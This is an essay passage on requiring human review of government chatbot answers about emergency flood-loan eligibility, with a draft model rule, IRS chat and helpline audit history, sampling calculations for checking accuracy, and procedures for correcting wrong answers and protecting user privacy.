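A government that wants a person to check a chatbot's answers about emergency loans will usually have to write that requirement itself, because existing law rarely contains one. It will also have to justify the requirement to the finance ministry that pays the reviewers and to applicants who want quick answers. The usual principles of good administration can help justify it, though they support human review less directly than they seem to.

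### Four principles of good administration

Fair procedure means, roughly, that officials consider a person's circumstances before they act and give her reasons afterwards. Ho and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued that fair procedure should protect dignity, transparency and trust as well as accuracy. A reviewer who notices that the café owner hasn't mentioned any staff and asks her about them treats her fairly in this sense.

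But some people would rather not have an official read their questions. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had applied for US food assistance and been refused at least once. Several had met hostile or suspicious caseworkers, and some expected to speak more openly to a machine because they would feel "watched less". Ten volunteers from an online forum can't show how common this is, but an agency that adds reviewers should expect some users to tell the chatbot less.

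Accountability requires a named official who is responsible for what the state tells people. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that nobody can properly contest or punish a government action without knowing which official or institution is responsible for it. When a chatbot gives the answer, the department can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame the language model. Naming an official settles who is responsible. This responsibility does not require the official to read each answer, since ministers are already responsible for many leaflets they have not read.

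Equal treatment means that two café owners in the same circumstances get the same answer. A generative chatbot may give them different answers because they worded the question differently. If an answer is wrong, the owner will probably discover the mistake only with an accountant's help. But reviewers can also treat people unequally. One may read a condition strictly and another loosely, and an agency with only two Spanish-speaking reviewers may keep Spanish speakers waiting longer.

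The strongest justification for requiring human review is the state's duty to people who have to rely on it. The government wrote the rules, invited the question and is the only body that can give an authoritative answer. US courts also generally refuse to hold the government to a wrong answer. But it owes these people a correct answer in time, so this duty would count against review if the chatbot gave correct answers more often without a reviewer.

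### Mathews v. Eldridge and a flood loan

American courts have a standard method for deciding how much procedure is enough. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government had to offer a man a hearing before it stopped his disability payments. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure wrongly takes that interest away, and the probable value of an extra safeguard
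- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

The majority sided with the government, so Eldridge did not get a hearing in advance.

The same factors can help someone decide whether to require review. Suppose a river floods a town on 3 March, and the government offers businesses loans of up to 20,000 at 1 per cent interest, repayable over three years. A business qualifies if it was trading in the flooded area that day and has at least 2,000 in losses that its insurance won't cover. Applications close on 30 April.

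The private interest is smaller than the amount of the loan, because the café owner has to repay it. If her alternative is a bank loan at 9 per cent, a wrong "no" costs her about 2,400 in extra interest (eight percentage points a year for three years on an average balance of 10,000). If no bank will lend to her, she may lose the café.

For the second factor, suppose 1,000 eligible owners ask the chatbot and it wrongly tells 40 of them that they don't qualify. Half of the 40 give up, losing a total of 48,000. With review, reviewers correct 32 of these answers but change 10 correct answers to a wrong "no", which leaves 18 wrong answers. Half of those 18 owners give up, losing a total of 21,600, so review saves the owners 26,400.

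Checking 1,000 answers costs the government only about 2,300, at three minutes an answer and 300 a day in pay for each reviewer. Delay is the larger burden, and the third factor handles it badly because it falls mostly on the owners. The remaining gain of 24,100 is about what ten owners together lose by giving up on the loan. If waiting for checked answers makes more than ten of the 1,000 owners give up, review does more harm than good.

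The analogy with Eldridge is weakest at the start, because he was losing payments he already received, whereas the café owner is asking about money she has never had. The agency could also argue that it took nothing from her, because she decided not to apply. A court might well accept this and never reach the three factors.

In another respect she needs protection more than Eldridge did. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, a claimant who won the later hearing received full back pay. She has no later hearing, and after 30 April she may have no loan to apply for. *Mathews* is therefore more useful as a checklist for drafting a rule than as an argument that the Constitution already requires one.

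### The case for testing the whole system instead

Ho and colleagues accept the three factors, but their conclusion is awkward for supporters of mandatory review. Nobody can weigh the factors without real numbers, and every number in the flood-loan calculation is invented. They argue that due process therefore requires agencies to keep measuring how well their systems perform. On this view, an agency should choose whichever combination of staff and software makes the fewest harmful mistakes, even if nobody reads each answer.

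Their argument draws on lawsuits that show how little individual cases do to improve a system. In the federal case over Michigan's fraud software, the court refused to let claimants sue as a class, which left four plaintiffs. The case ultimately depended on the wording of the notices they had received. Nobody had to explain why the software was so inaccurate or how officials had supervised its suppliers.

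Missouri had the opposite problem, a human process that failed people. Its food assistance agency had far too few staff and wrongly refused people for missing interviews they could not arrange. A judge ordered the agency to measure and report its average call waiting time and the share of refusals that were for missed interviews. Ho and colleagues see this as a model for what courts could demand of automated systems.

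They also show that testing official advice is practical. In 1987, auditors found that the US tax authority's helpline gave wrong or incomplete answers 38 per cent of the time. By 2008 the error rate was 9 per cent, and in 2023 the authority reported that 91.4 per cent of its answers about tax law were accurate. These figures show that an agency can check advice given over millions of calls without assigning a second person to each one. They don't prove that testing caused the improvement, and waiting times had got worse by 2008.

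Ho and colleagues think a human check at the last step can create "the façade of individualized due process". A reviewer who sees only the finished output cannot fix the design that produced it, and the agency feels less pressure to fix that design because somebody has signed off on the output. They would rather have experienced staff set the standards, look for weaknesses before launch, monitor the results and take over the difficult cases.

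This is a strong argument against requiring review without testing whether it works, but a weaker one for releasing personal answers without review on the first day of an emergency programme. Ho and colleagues would let agencies run small pilots before a full evaluation if they have good fallback arrangements. A relief fund that opens to a whole country within days is not a small pilot. Even a chatbot that tests very well will give some people wrong answers. If it wrongly turns away 2 per cent of eligible owners, measuring that error rate does not help them unless the agency also acts on it.

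The disagreement is over who should have to produce evidence. Ho and colleagues worry that if only new software has to prove itself, agencies will keep bad helplines that nobody tests. This is a fair worry, and agencies should test both chatbots and helplines. But until there is evidence, it seems right to put the burden on the agency that wants to release unchecked answers about people's entitlements. The agency controls the chatbot and can run the test, and the café owner, who can do neither, loses the money if the answer is wrong.

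### When review protects the agency

Green (2021), who studies how governments use algorithms, is more critical of oversight rules. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people often cannot do what the policies require. In those cases, he argues, the rules do harm because they make a faulty tool look safe enough to use and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to frontline staff.

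This could easily happen with the flood loan. The chatbot might wrongly turn away a hundred owners, and the agency's press office might point out that a trained official approved every answer, even though that official had 90 seconds for each one and no power to fix the chatbot. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), a notice from the Ford School, quotes Green making a similar point about Google's spam protection, whose human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

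Green proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification before the agency adopts the tool. The demand for evidence fits the Los Angeles experiment, in which caseworkers were less accurate than the suggestions they saw. Public approval is harder to arrange for a fund that has to open within days. A government could debate and adopt a standing rule between emergencies, so that each new scheme only has to publish its own test results.

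### Lighter alternatives

Warnings cost almost nothing, and several states already use them. According to Ho and colleagues, Michigan makes users accept a disclaimer before using its chatbot, while Indiana puts its terms behind a small link. South Dakota's chatbot opens every conversation by warning that its information may be out of date and suggesting that users check with the website or a live agent. The warning was justified, since the chatbot was the weakest of the five generative chatbots in the Stanford audit, but it gave users no way to know which answers to doubt.

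The assistant that Jo and colleagues showed to applicants also carried disclaimers, and the interviewers stressed the risk of errors. The researchers still thought that applicants' hopes for the assistant might partly come from trusting it too much. They recommend publishing performance figures so that people can use evidence to choose between AI and a caseworker. "About one in twelve of our answers on payroll leaves out a condition" would be a more useful warning than "AI can make mistakes", although few people would read either warning.

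Links to sources are worth including in every answer, but they leave the checking to someone who came to the chatbot to avoid reading the rules. A right to reach a person has a similar weakness because the individual has to notice a problem and pursue it, as Green argues about automated decisions. That right also depends on opening hours. US unemployment call centres generally open only from 8 am to 4 pm on weekdays, and some close as early as 2 pm.

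A more radical option is to have no chatbot. Bishop, Canellakis and Rucker wrote *What is a chatbot, anyway?* for U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that helps governments with technology. They think chatbots are usually the wrong solution and that agencies should focus on clear, well-organised web pages instead. Their claim that chatbots "cannot do a good job of giving accurate information" now looks too sweeping, since two states' chatbots got ten of eleven difficult questions right. But their advice about web pages holds even for an agency that wants a chatbot, because the chatbot will repeat any errors on those pages.

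Limiting the chatbot to pre-approved answers is the best of the lighter options. The flood loan has three conditions, on location, trading and losses, so guided yes-or-no questions would settle most cases without a queue. An agency that cannot recruit competent reviewers should choose this option and send unusual cases, such as an owner who trades from a van, to a helpline. Human review of answers the chatbot composes is worth adding only if it helps people whom the pre-approved answers can't.

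### A model rule

The following rule is this reference's own draft. No government has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Its numbers are starting points. The rule belongs in the legislation that creates the emergency fund, because an agency may not have the power to extend a deadline on its own.

> **1. Answers covered.** A reviewer must approve any answer composed by a language model before the chatbot gives it to a user, if the answer states whether the user, or a business like hers, qualifies, how much she can get, when she must act, or what she may have to repay. Pre-approved answers need no further approval.

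This clause makes the sorting rule a legal duty. The duty depends on what the answer tells the user, so an agency cannot avoid it by calling the chatbot an information service or adding a disclaimer. The phrase "a business like hers" covers owners who ask about their own case in general terms.

> **2. The reviewer.** A reviewer must have passed a practical test in checking answers about this programme, and must retake it when the rules change significantly. The agency must show her the whole conversation and the current rules. She may approve, change or withhold an answer, or ask the user for more facts. The agency must not set her a quota.

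The test should measure how often the reviewer corrects wrong answers (her rescue rate) and how often she makes correct answers wrong (her spoil rate). Letting her withhold an answer means she never has to guess. The ban on quotas addresses the tight schedules that Green describes. It will make managers uncomfortable because they will have to reduce the number of questions instead.

> **3. The responsible official.** The agency must publish the name of a senior official who is responsible for the answers the public gets from the chatbot and its reviewers. A reviewer's approval does not reduce the agency's responsibility. The agency must not punish a reviewer for an honest mistake.

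Without this clause, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame, although she didn't choose the chatbot or the staffing. The agency can still retrain or move a reviewer who keeps missing errors. Naming a senior official achieves very little unless that official has the authority to switch the chatbot off.

> **4. Time limit.** The agency must send the checked answer within four working hours. While the user waits, the chatbot must show her the pre-approved text of the rule, when to expect the answer, and a notice that she can apply without waiting. If the agency misses the limit, it must treat an application she makes in the next five working days as made on the day she asked.

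Telling people to apply anyway should reduce the number who give up while they wait. The last sentence makes the agency responsible for its own delays. In a scheme with a fixed budget, the money may be gone by the time a late application arrives, so the agency would need to hold back a small reserve.

> **5. Surge procedure.** When the agency expects to miss the time limit for more than one in ten of these answers, the chatbot must stop composing them and offer pre-approved answers and guided questions instead. Reviewers must take the remaining questions in order of deadline. The agency must not release unchecked answers or shorten the checks to clear the queue.

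Unlike the emergency exemptions from US staffing rules, this clause reduces the service instead of the protection. Owners in unusual situations will get less help during the surge, and some will resent waiting when the chatbot could have answered them at once. The procedure should be set in advance because a manager with 15,000 people in the queue will be strongly tempted to approve everything.

> **6. Records.** For each checked answer, the agency must keep the question, the draft, the final answer, the reviewer's identity and the versions of the model and the rules, for as long as it can demand the money back. It must let the user download a copy. The chatbot must tell users before they type that staff may read the conversation.

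A wrong "yes" may come to light only months later, so a short retention period would destroy the evidence before the owner needs it. Caputo proposes a similar file for each government AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An agency should keep both files, because a system file cannot show what the chatbot told a particular owner. The notice about staff lets people who would feel watched use the fixed answers instead.

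> **7. Performance test.** Before the chatbot may compose the answers in clause 1, the agency must put the same questions to the chatbot alone, to the chatbot with reviewers and to helpline staff. Experts must mark the answers without knowing their source. The agency must publish the rate of serious errors for each type of question. It must repeat the test every three months and after any significant change to the model or the rules. If review does not clearly reduce serious errors, the agency must use pre-approved answers until it does.

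This clause makes the central demand of Ho and colleagues part of the requirement. Suppose the chatbot alone makes 40 serious errors in 400 answers. If reviewers fix 30 and add 4, the total falls to 14 and the agency can go ahead. If they fix 12 and add 9, the total falls only to 37. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the agency has no good evidence that its reviewers are helping.

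The test has to include the staff because software and people can fail in combination. In 1989, the US tax authority tried software that guided helpline staff through the questions to ask a taxpayer. Early results suggested a 21 per cent improvement in accuracy, but auditors found that the authority had not considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all.

Wisconsin's experience shows why one test is not enough. During the pandemic, its unemployment agency used a machine-learning model to release held claims, but tested it only at the start. Ho and colleagues report that the model's projected error rate later varied from week to week, between 5.5 and 26.8 per cent. Caputo likewise proposes that a significant change to a model should trigger a new procedure. In an emergency, rules may change too often for a full test each time. The agency could instead retest only the questions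 that a change affects, and use fixed answers for them in the meantime.

> **8. Relaxing and ending review.** The agency may stop checking a type of answer if the chatbot, without human review, makes no more than one serious error in total across two successive tests, each with at least 300 questions of that type. Before stopping, the agency must publish the results and invite comments for 14 days. Checking must resume after a significant change to the model or the rules. This rule expires a year after the programme closes.

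One serious error in 600 answers means the true rate is probably below 1 per cent. A reviewer who spoiled 1 per cent of the right answers among those 600 would add about six errors and fix at most one. The comment period is a short version of the public approval that Green wants.

Ho and colleagues could object that this standard is too strict, since a chatbot that makes serious errors in 3 per cent of answers may still be much better than a helpline that makes them in 10 per cent. This is a good objection for unusual questions that fixed answers can't cover, and an agency with solid figures for its helpline could reasonably set a looser limit for those questions. The objection is weak for common questions, because fixed answers should contain fewer serious errors than either the chatbot's or the helpline's.

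The requirement has an expiry date because administrative procedures tend to accumulate. In Caputo's example, changing a single number in a US air-quality standard took three years and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. A review rule written for this year's chatbots could become a similar burden if nobody has to reconsider it.

### One question about the flood loan

At 9 p.m. on 28 April, two days before applications close, the café owner writes: "My café flooded, but my insurer is paying for new equipment. Can I still get the loan?" The chatbot drafts this reply: "No. The loan is for businesses with uninsured losses, and your insurance covers your equipment."

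The draft tells her whether she qualifies, so the software holds it under clause 1. She sees the approved text of the three conditions, a promise of an answer by one o'clock the next day and a reminder that she can apply now. Some owners would apply at that point, but she has always assumed that insured businesses are excluded, so she waits.

A reviewer opens the question at 9.20 the next morning, with the conditions beside it. The café was in the flooded area, but the owner hasn't confirmed that she was trading on 3 March or mentioned any losses except the equipment. The reviewer withholds the draft and asks about both. The owner replies that she was open that morning, threw away 1,400 of food and paid 900 for cleaning, neither of which her policy covers. Her uninsured losses are 2,300, just above the minimum. The reviewer tells her that she meets all three conditions on these figures, and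 that she needs to apply by midnight on 30 April and keep her receipts.

A careless reviewer could easily have approved the original draft. It correctly mentions uninsured losses, as does the official rule on the screen, but it wrongly assumes that the equipment was all she had lost. The agency should put questions like this in the performance test, since a reviewer who only compares the draft with the rule will miss the error.

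If the surge procedure had been in force that night, the chatbot would have asked her whether she had at least 2,000 in losses that her insurance wouldn't cover. She might well have clicked "no", because she was thinking about the equipment and didn't know that spoiled food and cleaning counted. The approved question would have protected her only if it had listed both.

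## Checking that the review works and correcting wrong answers

A performance test before launch shows whether reviewers can catch a chatbot's errors, but not whether they still do so weeks later, when the rules have changed and the queue is long. The agency therefore has to keep checking answers that people have already received and, when it finds a wrong one, remedy the error for everyone who got it. The US tax authority has done this checking fairly well on its telephone helpline but, according to a recent audit, hardly at all on its chat service.

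### The audit of the IRS chat service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs a rule-based chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. Users can move from it to a live chat with staff. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, audited both in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). These chats deal with ordinary tax debts, but an emergency programme would also use a chatbot, a handover to staff and a log of what everyone wrote.

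In March 2025, the auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's buttons and found 29 replies (14 per cent) that needed improvement. Some contained broken links, and one offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors also typed 53 words or phrases into the search box, and 44 of these (83 per cent) produced an inadequate reply or none. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms returned programming code. The Spanish version had no search box.

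Neither figure is a rate of serious errors, since a broken link rarely deprives anyone of a right, and the auditors did not weight their tests by what users ask. But a manager who checked the chatbot only by clicking through its menus would have thought it mostly worked, while people who typed their own questions got almost nothing useful from it.

The IRS had never assessed whether its chat services were accurate or effective, yet it made live chat permanent in June 2025. Managers read one live chat per employee per month, which, with the 159 live chat staff in early 2025, would be about 0.6 per cent of the roughly 27,000 monthly chats in the auditors' data. The results did not count towards anyone's appraisal. The chatbot also asked users whether its information had been helpful and said their feedback would help to improve the service, but officials told the auditors that they neither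 collected nor reviewed the replies.

The auditors then picked 40 employees whose records suggested they had worked on several live chats at once, read the transcripts and confirmed it for 24. Twelve of the 24 had done so while at least one chat was with a taxpayer who had verified her identity to discuss her own account. An employee who switches between chats may send one person an answer meant for another, or disclose someone's tax details to a stranger. Managers believed staff could have only one identity-verified chat open at a time, but two employees told the auditors they were allowed several. The 40 were not a random sample, so the 60 per cent rate found among them does not apply to the whole staff.

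The service's own statistics were little help. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the software allowed only three. Managers agreed that the figure was wrong. IT officials suspected that employees were leaving finished chats open and that this distorted the calculated chat lengths. The system closed such chats only after four hours. The IRS limited staff to one chat at a time in April 2025, but its reports for September to November still showed people working on as many as 11. By December, neither the IRS nor its supplier had found the cause.

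The IRS agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations. It said it had already carried out four, including formal reviews of live-chat staff and written procedures for their managers. It also said it had fixed the broken links and inadequate replies. It was vaguer about measurement. When the auditors recommended setting performance measures, the IRS agreed to evaluate its existing data and "make recommendations based on the results", which might not lead to a working measure.

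### How bad records make a review look sound

A figure of 603 does little harm because nobody believes it. The same fault can also produce figures that look reasonable. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of 129 drafts and leaves one more open for four hours. Her average is:

(43 + 240) ÷ 130 = 2.2 minutes per draft

A reviewer's average checking time can suggest careful work even when her median is 20 seconds and she is barely reading the drafts. An agency should therefore never rely on the average alone.

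IRS employees were also supposed to give each closed chat one outcome code, but the reports for 2023 and 2024 contained 635,684 codes for 613,056 chats because some employees entered several codes for a chat and others entered none. Managers knew that the totals did not match but had not investigated. A review log could similarly show 10,400 approvals for 10,000 answers. Some reviewers may have clicked twice, but the duplicates could also hide hundreds of answers that went out unchecked.

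The way a measure is defined can make a service look better than it is, even when the counts are right. The IRS counted a chat as resolved if the employee had referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS, and it excluded people who gave up before reaching anyone. When TIGTA included those people, the share of chats resolved fell from 58 per cent to 46 per cent.

An earlier dispute about walk-in tax centres was also about whether to count attempts that produced no answer. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Study raises taxing points about IRS help centers*, auditors got a wrong answer in 28 per cent of their attempts, were told to do their own research in 12 per cent and got no service in 3 per cent. They got a right answer in the other 57 per cent (45 per cent complete and 12 per cent incomplete). The IRS left out the attempts that produced no answer and calculated an accuracy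 rate of 67 per cent (57 ÷ 85). An agency could raise its chatbot's score in the same way by leaving out everyone who abandoned the review queue.

### How the IRS tested its telephone answers

Measurements of the IRS helpline's accuracy go back much further. Ho and colleagues trace them to a 1978 audit, which found 87 per cent of answers correct in a small sample. Larger tests found more errors. For GAO's *Tax Administration* (1987), auditors made 1,574 anonymous calls to 29 sites and found 21 per cent of the answers incorrect. A figure of 38 per cent for that year probably also counts incomplete answers. In 1988, GAO found that 36 per cent were incorrect.

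Changes to the rules probably contributed to the increase. The Los Angeles Times article *Proving IRS Caused 'Errors' Won't Be Easy* describes staff struggling with the many revisions since the Tax Reform Act of 1986. GAO found that staff had the most difficulty with recent changes in the law and with questions that required asking the caller for more facts. A new relief scheme presents both difficulties.

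By 1989, the IRS was making the test calls itself, using a method that benefit agencies could copy. It agreed with GAO on 62 questions and what would count as a correct answer to each. Batcher and Scheuren explain in *The IRS Test Call Program* that many of the questions were based on real callers' opening questions, which staff had written down during two three-hour blocks. The test callers posed as taxpayers and noted which facts the employee asked for and which points she made. A computer later scored the calls, giving no credit to an employee who gave the right answer without asking for the necessary facts.

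GAO's *Tax Administration* (1990) reports that eight callers made 14,876 calls to the IRS in 11 weeks, and that staff answered 62.8 per cent correctly. GAO also listened to 577 randomly chosen calls and marked them independently. It disagreed with the IRS's marks on 60 of them, but the disagreements went in both directions, so the totals were close. GAO marked 67.2 per cent of the answers correct, and the IRS marked 65.8 per cent correct.

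Scores depend heavily on who does the marking. Before the test calls began, quality staff at each site monitored their own colleagues and gave them very high scores that did not match GAO's. In 1988, the IRS borrowed 31 test callers from other jobs and gave them little training. Their weekly scores for the helpline ranged from 64.1 to 90.4 per cent. The permanent team of eight, who trained together and met daily, narrowed this gap in 1989 but did not close it. This is another reason to have two experts mark the chatbot's answers.

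An agency can also loosen its standard for a correct answer after testing begins. About two weeks into the 1989 test, the IRS decided that some answers below the agreed standard were "not wrong", and proposed to count them as successes. In GAO's example, a person who sold her home could defer the tax only if she bought another within a set period and moved in. The IRS wanted to give credit to an employee who mentioned the period but not the need to move in. That omission is the same kind of mistake as leaving out the café owner's payroll condition. GAO's *IRS' Telephone Assistance Program* (1989) reports that the IRS gave an error rate of 30.8 per cent in March, based on only 29 of the 62 questions. Under the agreed standard, the rate for the whole season was 37.2 per cent.

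Accuracy on the test questions then rose quickly, to 77 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 1992, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1992). The IRS later replaced test calls with central monitoring of calls, as CBS News reported, so figures from the two periods are not strictly comparable. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2008) gives an accuracy rate of 90.3 per cent for tax-law questions in the first half of 2008.

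That was also the year the helpline had to deal with an emergency programme. Congress had ordered the IRS to send economic stimulus payments to over 100 million households, and calls more than doubled to 118 million in six months. Staff answered as accurately as before, but the share of callers who got through to one fell from 81 to 57 per cent. The two rates can be multiplied to estimate how many people who wanted to speak to someone got a right answer:

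2007: 0.809 × 0.907 = 73 per cent
2008: 0.567 × 0.903 = 51 per cent

An agency that published only its accuracy rate would have reported almost no change. The IRS also fell behind on letters because it moved staff from letters to telephones. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS, found that the share of letters that were overdue rose from about 23 per cent in January 2008 to more than 57 per cent in August. She proposed a permanent telephone unit that would handle disasters and late changes in tax law and could do ordinary work in quiet years. A government could keep a reserve of trained chatbot reviewers on the same basis.

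### How many answers to read

Test questions show how well a service answers what the testers thought to ask. To find out how well it answers everyone else, the agency has to read a sample of real answers. For a simple random sample, the number it needs is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *E*²

Here *p* is the expected share of right answers, *E* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95 per cent confidence. If the agency expects 90 per cent accuracy, roughly what GOV.UK Chat achieved, and wants to be within 3 points, the calculation is:

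3.8416 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03² = 384.2, so 385 answers

Reviewers need to sample almost the same number of answers to distinguish a chatbot that is 90 per cent accurate from one that is 80 per cent accurate, whether the chatbot gave 50,000 answers that week or 5 million.

But 385 answers are too few for rare and expensive mistakes. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of answers contain a serious error, which at 10,000 questions a day affects 50 people daily. The chance that the sample contains none of these errors is:

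0.995³⁸⁵ = 0.145

An agency that reads 385 answers every week would therefore find no serious errors in about one week out of seven, and might wrongly take that as a sign that the chatbot is working well. It would need to read 598 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and about 3,060 to estimate the rate of serious errors to within 0.25 percentage points.

The agency can find more serious errors by reading more of the answers that are likely to contain them. Suppose 15 per cent of answers concern eligibility or deadlines, 3 per cent of these contain a serious error, and the other answers hardly ever do. The overall rate is still about 0.5 per cent. A random sample of 385 answers includes about 58 on eligibility or deadlines, and there is a 17 per cent chance that none of those 58 contains a serious error. If experts instead read 385 answers on eligibility or deadlines,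 they should find about 12 serious errors, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 100,000.

Even then, the estimated rate would be 3 per cent, plus or minus about 1.7 points. To narrow the margin to one point, the experts need to read 1,118 eligibility and deadline answers, which takes 112 hours at six minutes each, or a little over four days for a team of four. A margin of 3 points is fine for overall accuracy, but here it would mean a serious-error rate anywhere from zero to 6 per cent. In a small scheme with 45 eligibility and deadline answers a day, experts could read them all.

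The agency should include answers that reviewers have approved in the sample, without telling the experts which ones were approved. As with test questions, it should weight the results by type of answer before it publishes an overall error rate. It should also draw more answers than it needs, because some will be unusable. GAO planned to monitor 830 test calls in 1989 but could use only 577, and its margin of error grew from 2.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

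A monthly sample may still miss a short-lived fault. If a rule changes on Tuesday and the chatbot gives the old version until Friday, few of the month's sampled answers will come from those three days. The agency should read extra answers after every change. It could also borrow another idea from the IRS, which asked 29 of its questions at every site every week to detect trends and used the other 33 to improve its national estimate. An emergency programme could put about 30 fixed questions to its chatbot every morning. They would not give a reliable error rate, but staff would see any unexpected change in an answer the same day.

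### Why the approval rate is misleading

The share of drafts a reviewer approves is a poor measure of their work, because careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. Many agencies will be tempted to use it anyway, since the software counts it automatically. If two people each check 1,000 drafts, 50 of which are wrong, a careful reviewer who rejects only those 50 approves 950. A careless reviewer who rejects 50 at random also approves 950, probably including most of the wrong ones.

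| | Reviewer who checks the rule | Reviewer who tidies the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts that she fixes | 45 | 3 |
| Right drafts that she changes | 5 | 47 |
| Drafts that she approves unchanged | 950 | 950 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Rescue rate | 90% | 6% |

Their manager can't tell them apart because he doesn't know which drafts were wrong. Planted errors solve this problem much as the IRS test calls did, because the agency knows the right answer in advance. A reviewer who sees 20 planted errors a week sees 260 in 13 weeks. If she catches 80 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to discuss with her.

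But planted errors only test for mistakes the agency already knows about, so it should compare the results with the experts' sample. If the chatbot gets 10 per cent of drafts wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of planted errors, about 2 per cent of the answers people receive should be wrong, plus any correct drafts that reviewers have made wrong. If the experts find that 6 per cent are wrong, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot, or reviewers have learned to recognise them.

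Other signs of a failing review are cheap to look for:

| Sign | Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve more drafts when the queue is long | They are skimming | Compare their rescue rates on busy and quiet days |
| The median check takes a few seconds | They are approving drafts unread | Plant errors in the types of answer they check fastest |
| Approvals and answers do not add up | Some answers go out unchecked | Trace 50 answers from question to reply |
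| Accuracy jumps when the marking rules change | The standard has slipped | Mark the same old answers under both sets of rules |
| Local scores are much higher than outside ones | Staff are marking colleagues generously | Have a central team mark answers without knowing their source |
| Nobody complains about a wrong "no" | The people affected have given up | Contact people who asked but did not apply |

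### What to do after finding a wrong answer

Suppose a relief scheme closed on 30 June. On 10 July, an expert reading a sample of the chatbot's answers discovers that it had been wrongly telling owners since 2 June that part-time employees did not count towards the payroll condition.

The agency should immediately block the chatbot's wrong answer and replace it with approved text, since people may still be asking about appeals or a second round. It should keep a copy of the wrong answer and find the source of the mistake. If the source is the agency's website, correcting only the chatbot would leave call-centre staff and reviewers repeating the mistake, as happened with the Canadian confusion over net income.

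Next, staff search the logs for everyone who received the wrong answer. A search for "part-time" finds 600 conversations, and staff confirm that 420 of them contain the mistake. But some owners will have used other words, such as "my Saturday girl" or "two students who help out", so staff should also read a random sample of the other eligibility conversations from June. If there are 5,400 of these and a sample of 400 contains 2 more cases, the search probably missed about 27 people, though the true number could be close to a hundred.

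The agency then contacts everyone it can. The message should quote the wrong statement, give the correct rule and explain how to apply now. It should not ask for bank details, because people would take it for a scam. For owners who left no contact details, the agency can put a notice in the chatbot and on the application page, and ask accountants and trade associations to pass it on. If the chatbot had wrongly said "yes", speed would matter even more, because the owners might not have spent the money yet.

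Owners who gave up also need a new deadline. A fair rule would give them as many days as they had left when they got the wrong answer. If the café owner asked on 3 June, with 27 days left, and the correction reaches her on 14 July, she should have until 10 August. Setting this rule in advance would spare people the 20-month wait that the Canadian students had.

Some people may falsely claim that the chatbot misled them. The agency can be lenient, because late applicants still have to meet every other condition, so a false claim would get them only what they could have had by applying on time. If the scheme has a fixed budget, however, they might take money from someone else, so the agency should give priority to owners whose conversations it can find.

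Repayment after a wrong "yes" is harder. In 1987, when GAO was finding many errors in the IRS's telephone advice, taxpayers remained responsible for filing correct returns whatever they had been told. But the IRS commissioner, Lawrence Gibbs, said he "would not anticipate" penalties for mistakes caused by the advice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22% of IRS Phone Advice Is Wrong, Study Finds*. It seems an agency should at least waive penalties and interest, since the claimant did nothing wrong.

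Whether to waive the debt itself should depend on what she told the chatbot, what it replied and what she did with the money. The UK tax authority, HMRC, already considers similar questions when it has given wrong advice, including whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced the taxpayer and whether she would end up worse off. According to Which?, the advice may bind HMRC if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power.

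An agency could use the same questions to decide on waivers. If the café owner gave the chatbot accurate facts, got a clear "yes" and spent the grant on wages, the agency should normally let her keep it. If she still has the money, the agency could ask for it back without penalty. If she left out a fact the chatbot had asked for, the agency could let her repay in instalments. The consumer group Which? thinks users of GOV.UK Chat are unlikely to escape a fine or penalty by blaming its mistakes, because the app repeatedly tells them to check the official guidance. A waiver policy should not count a general disclaimer against users, since every user sees it and almost every claim would fail.

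### Tracing users and protecting their privacy

All of this requires the agency to know who received a wrong answer. GOV.UK Chat is designed to make that difficult. Which? reports that users can see their conversations for 90 days and that the government keeps its logs for 12 months, separately from users' sign-in identities. The chatbot is also meant to keep phone numbers and bank details out of the logs.

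These protections are sensible because people ask benefit chatbots about illness, debt and separation. But the protections can also leave a person without evidence. Suppose the café owner gets a wrong "yes" on 1 March and a repayment demand in November. Her own copy will have disappeared around the end of May, and the government's copy will have no name on it. By the following March, the government's copy will be gone too, and a dispute could easily last longer than that, as some over CERB have.

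Keeping every conversation under the user's name for five years would solve the evidence problem, but it would create a large file of people's private troubles, which another department might want to search for fraud. It would be better to store the evidence separately from the user's identity until the user chooses to connect them. The chatbot could put a random reference number on the downloadable copy that the model rule requires. The agency would file its own record of the answer under that number instead of a name, and delete the rest of the conversation much sooner. If the café owner later needed to prove what the chatbot had told her, she could provide the number.

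Reference numbers also let the agency announce an error without knowing who received the wrong answer. It could set up a page where people enter their number to find out whether their answer was wrong. However, this only helps people who kept their number and heard about the page, and someone who was told they didn't qualify and accepted it has little reason to keep the number or look for a correction.

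The chatbot should ask, "Would you like us to contact you if we find a mistake in this answer?" The agency could keep the email address or phone number in a separate file, use it only for corrections and delete it when the repayment period ends. Staff who review conversations would not need access to that file.

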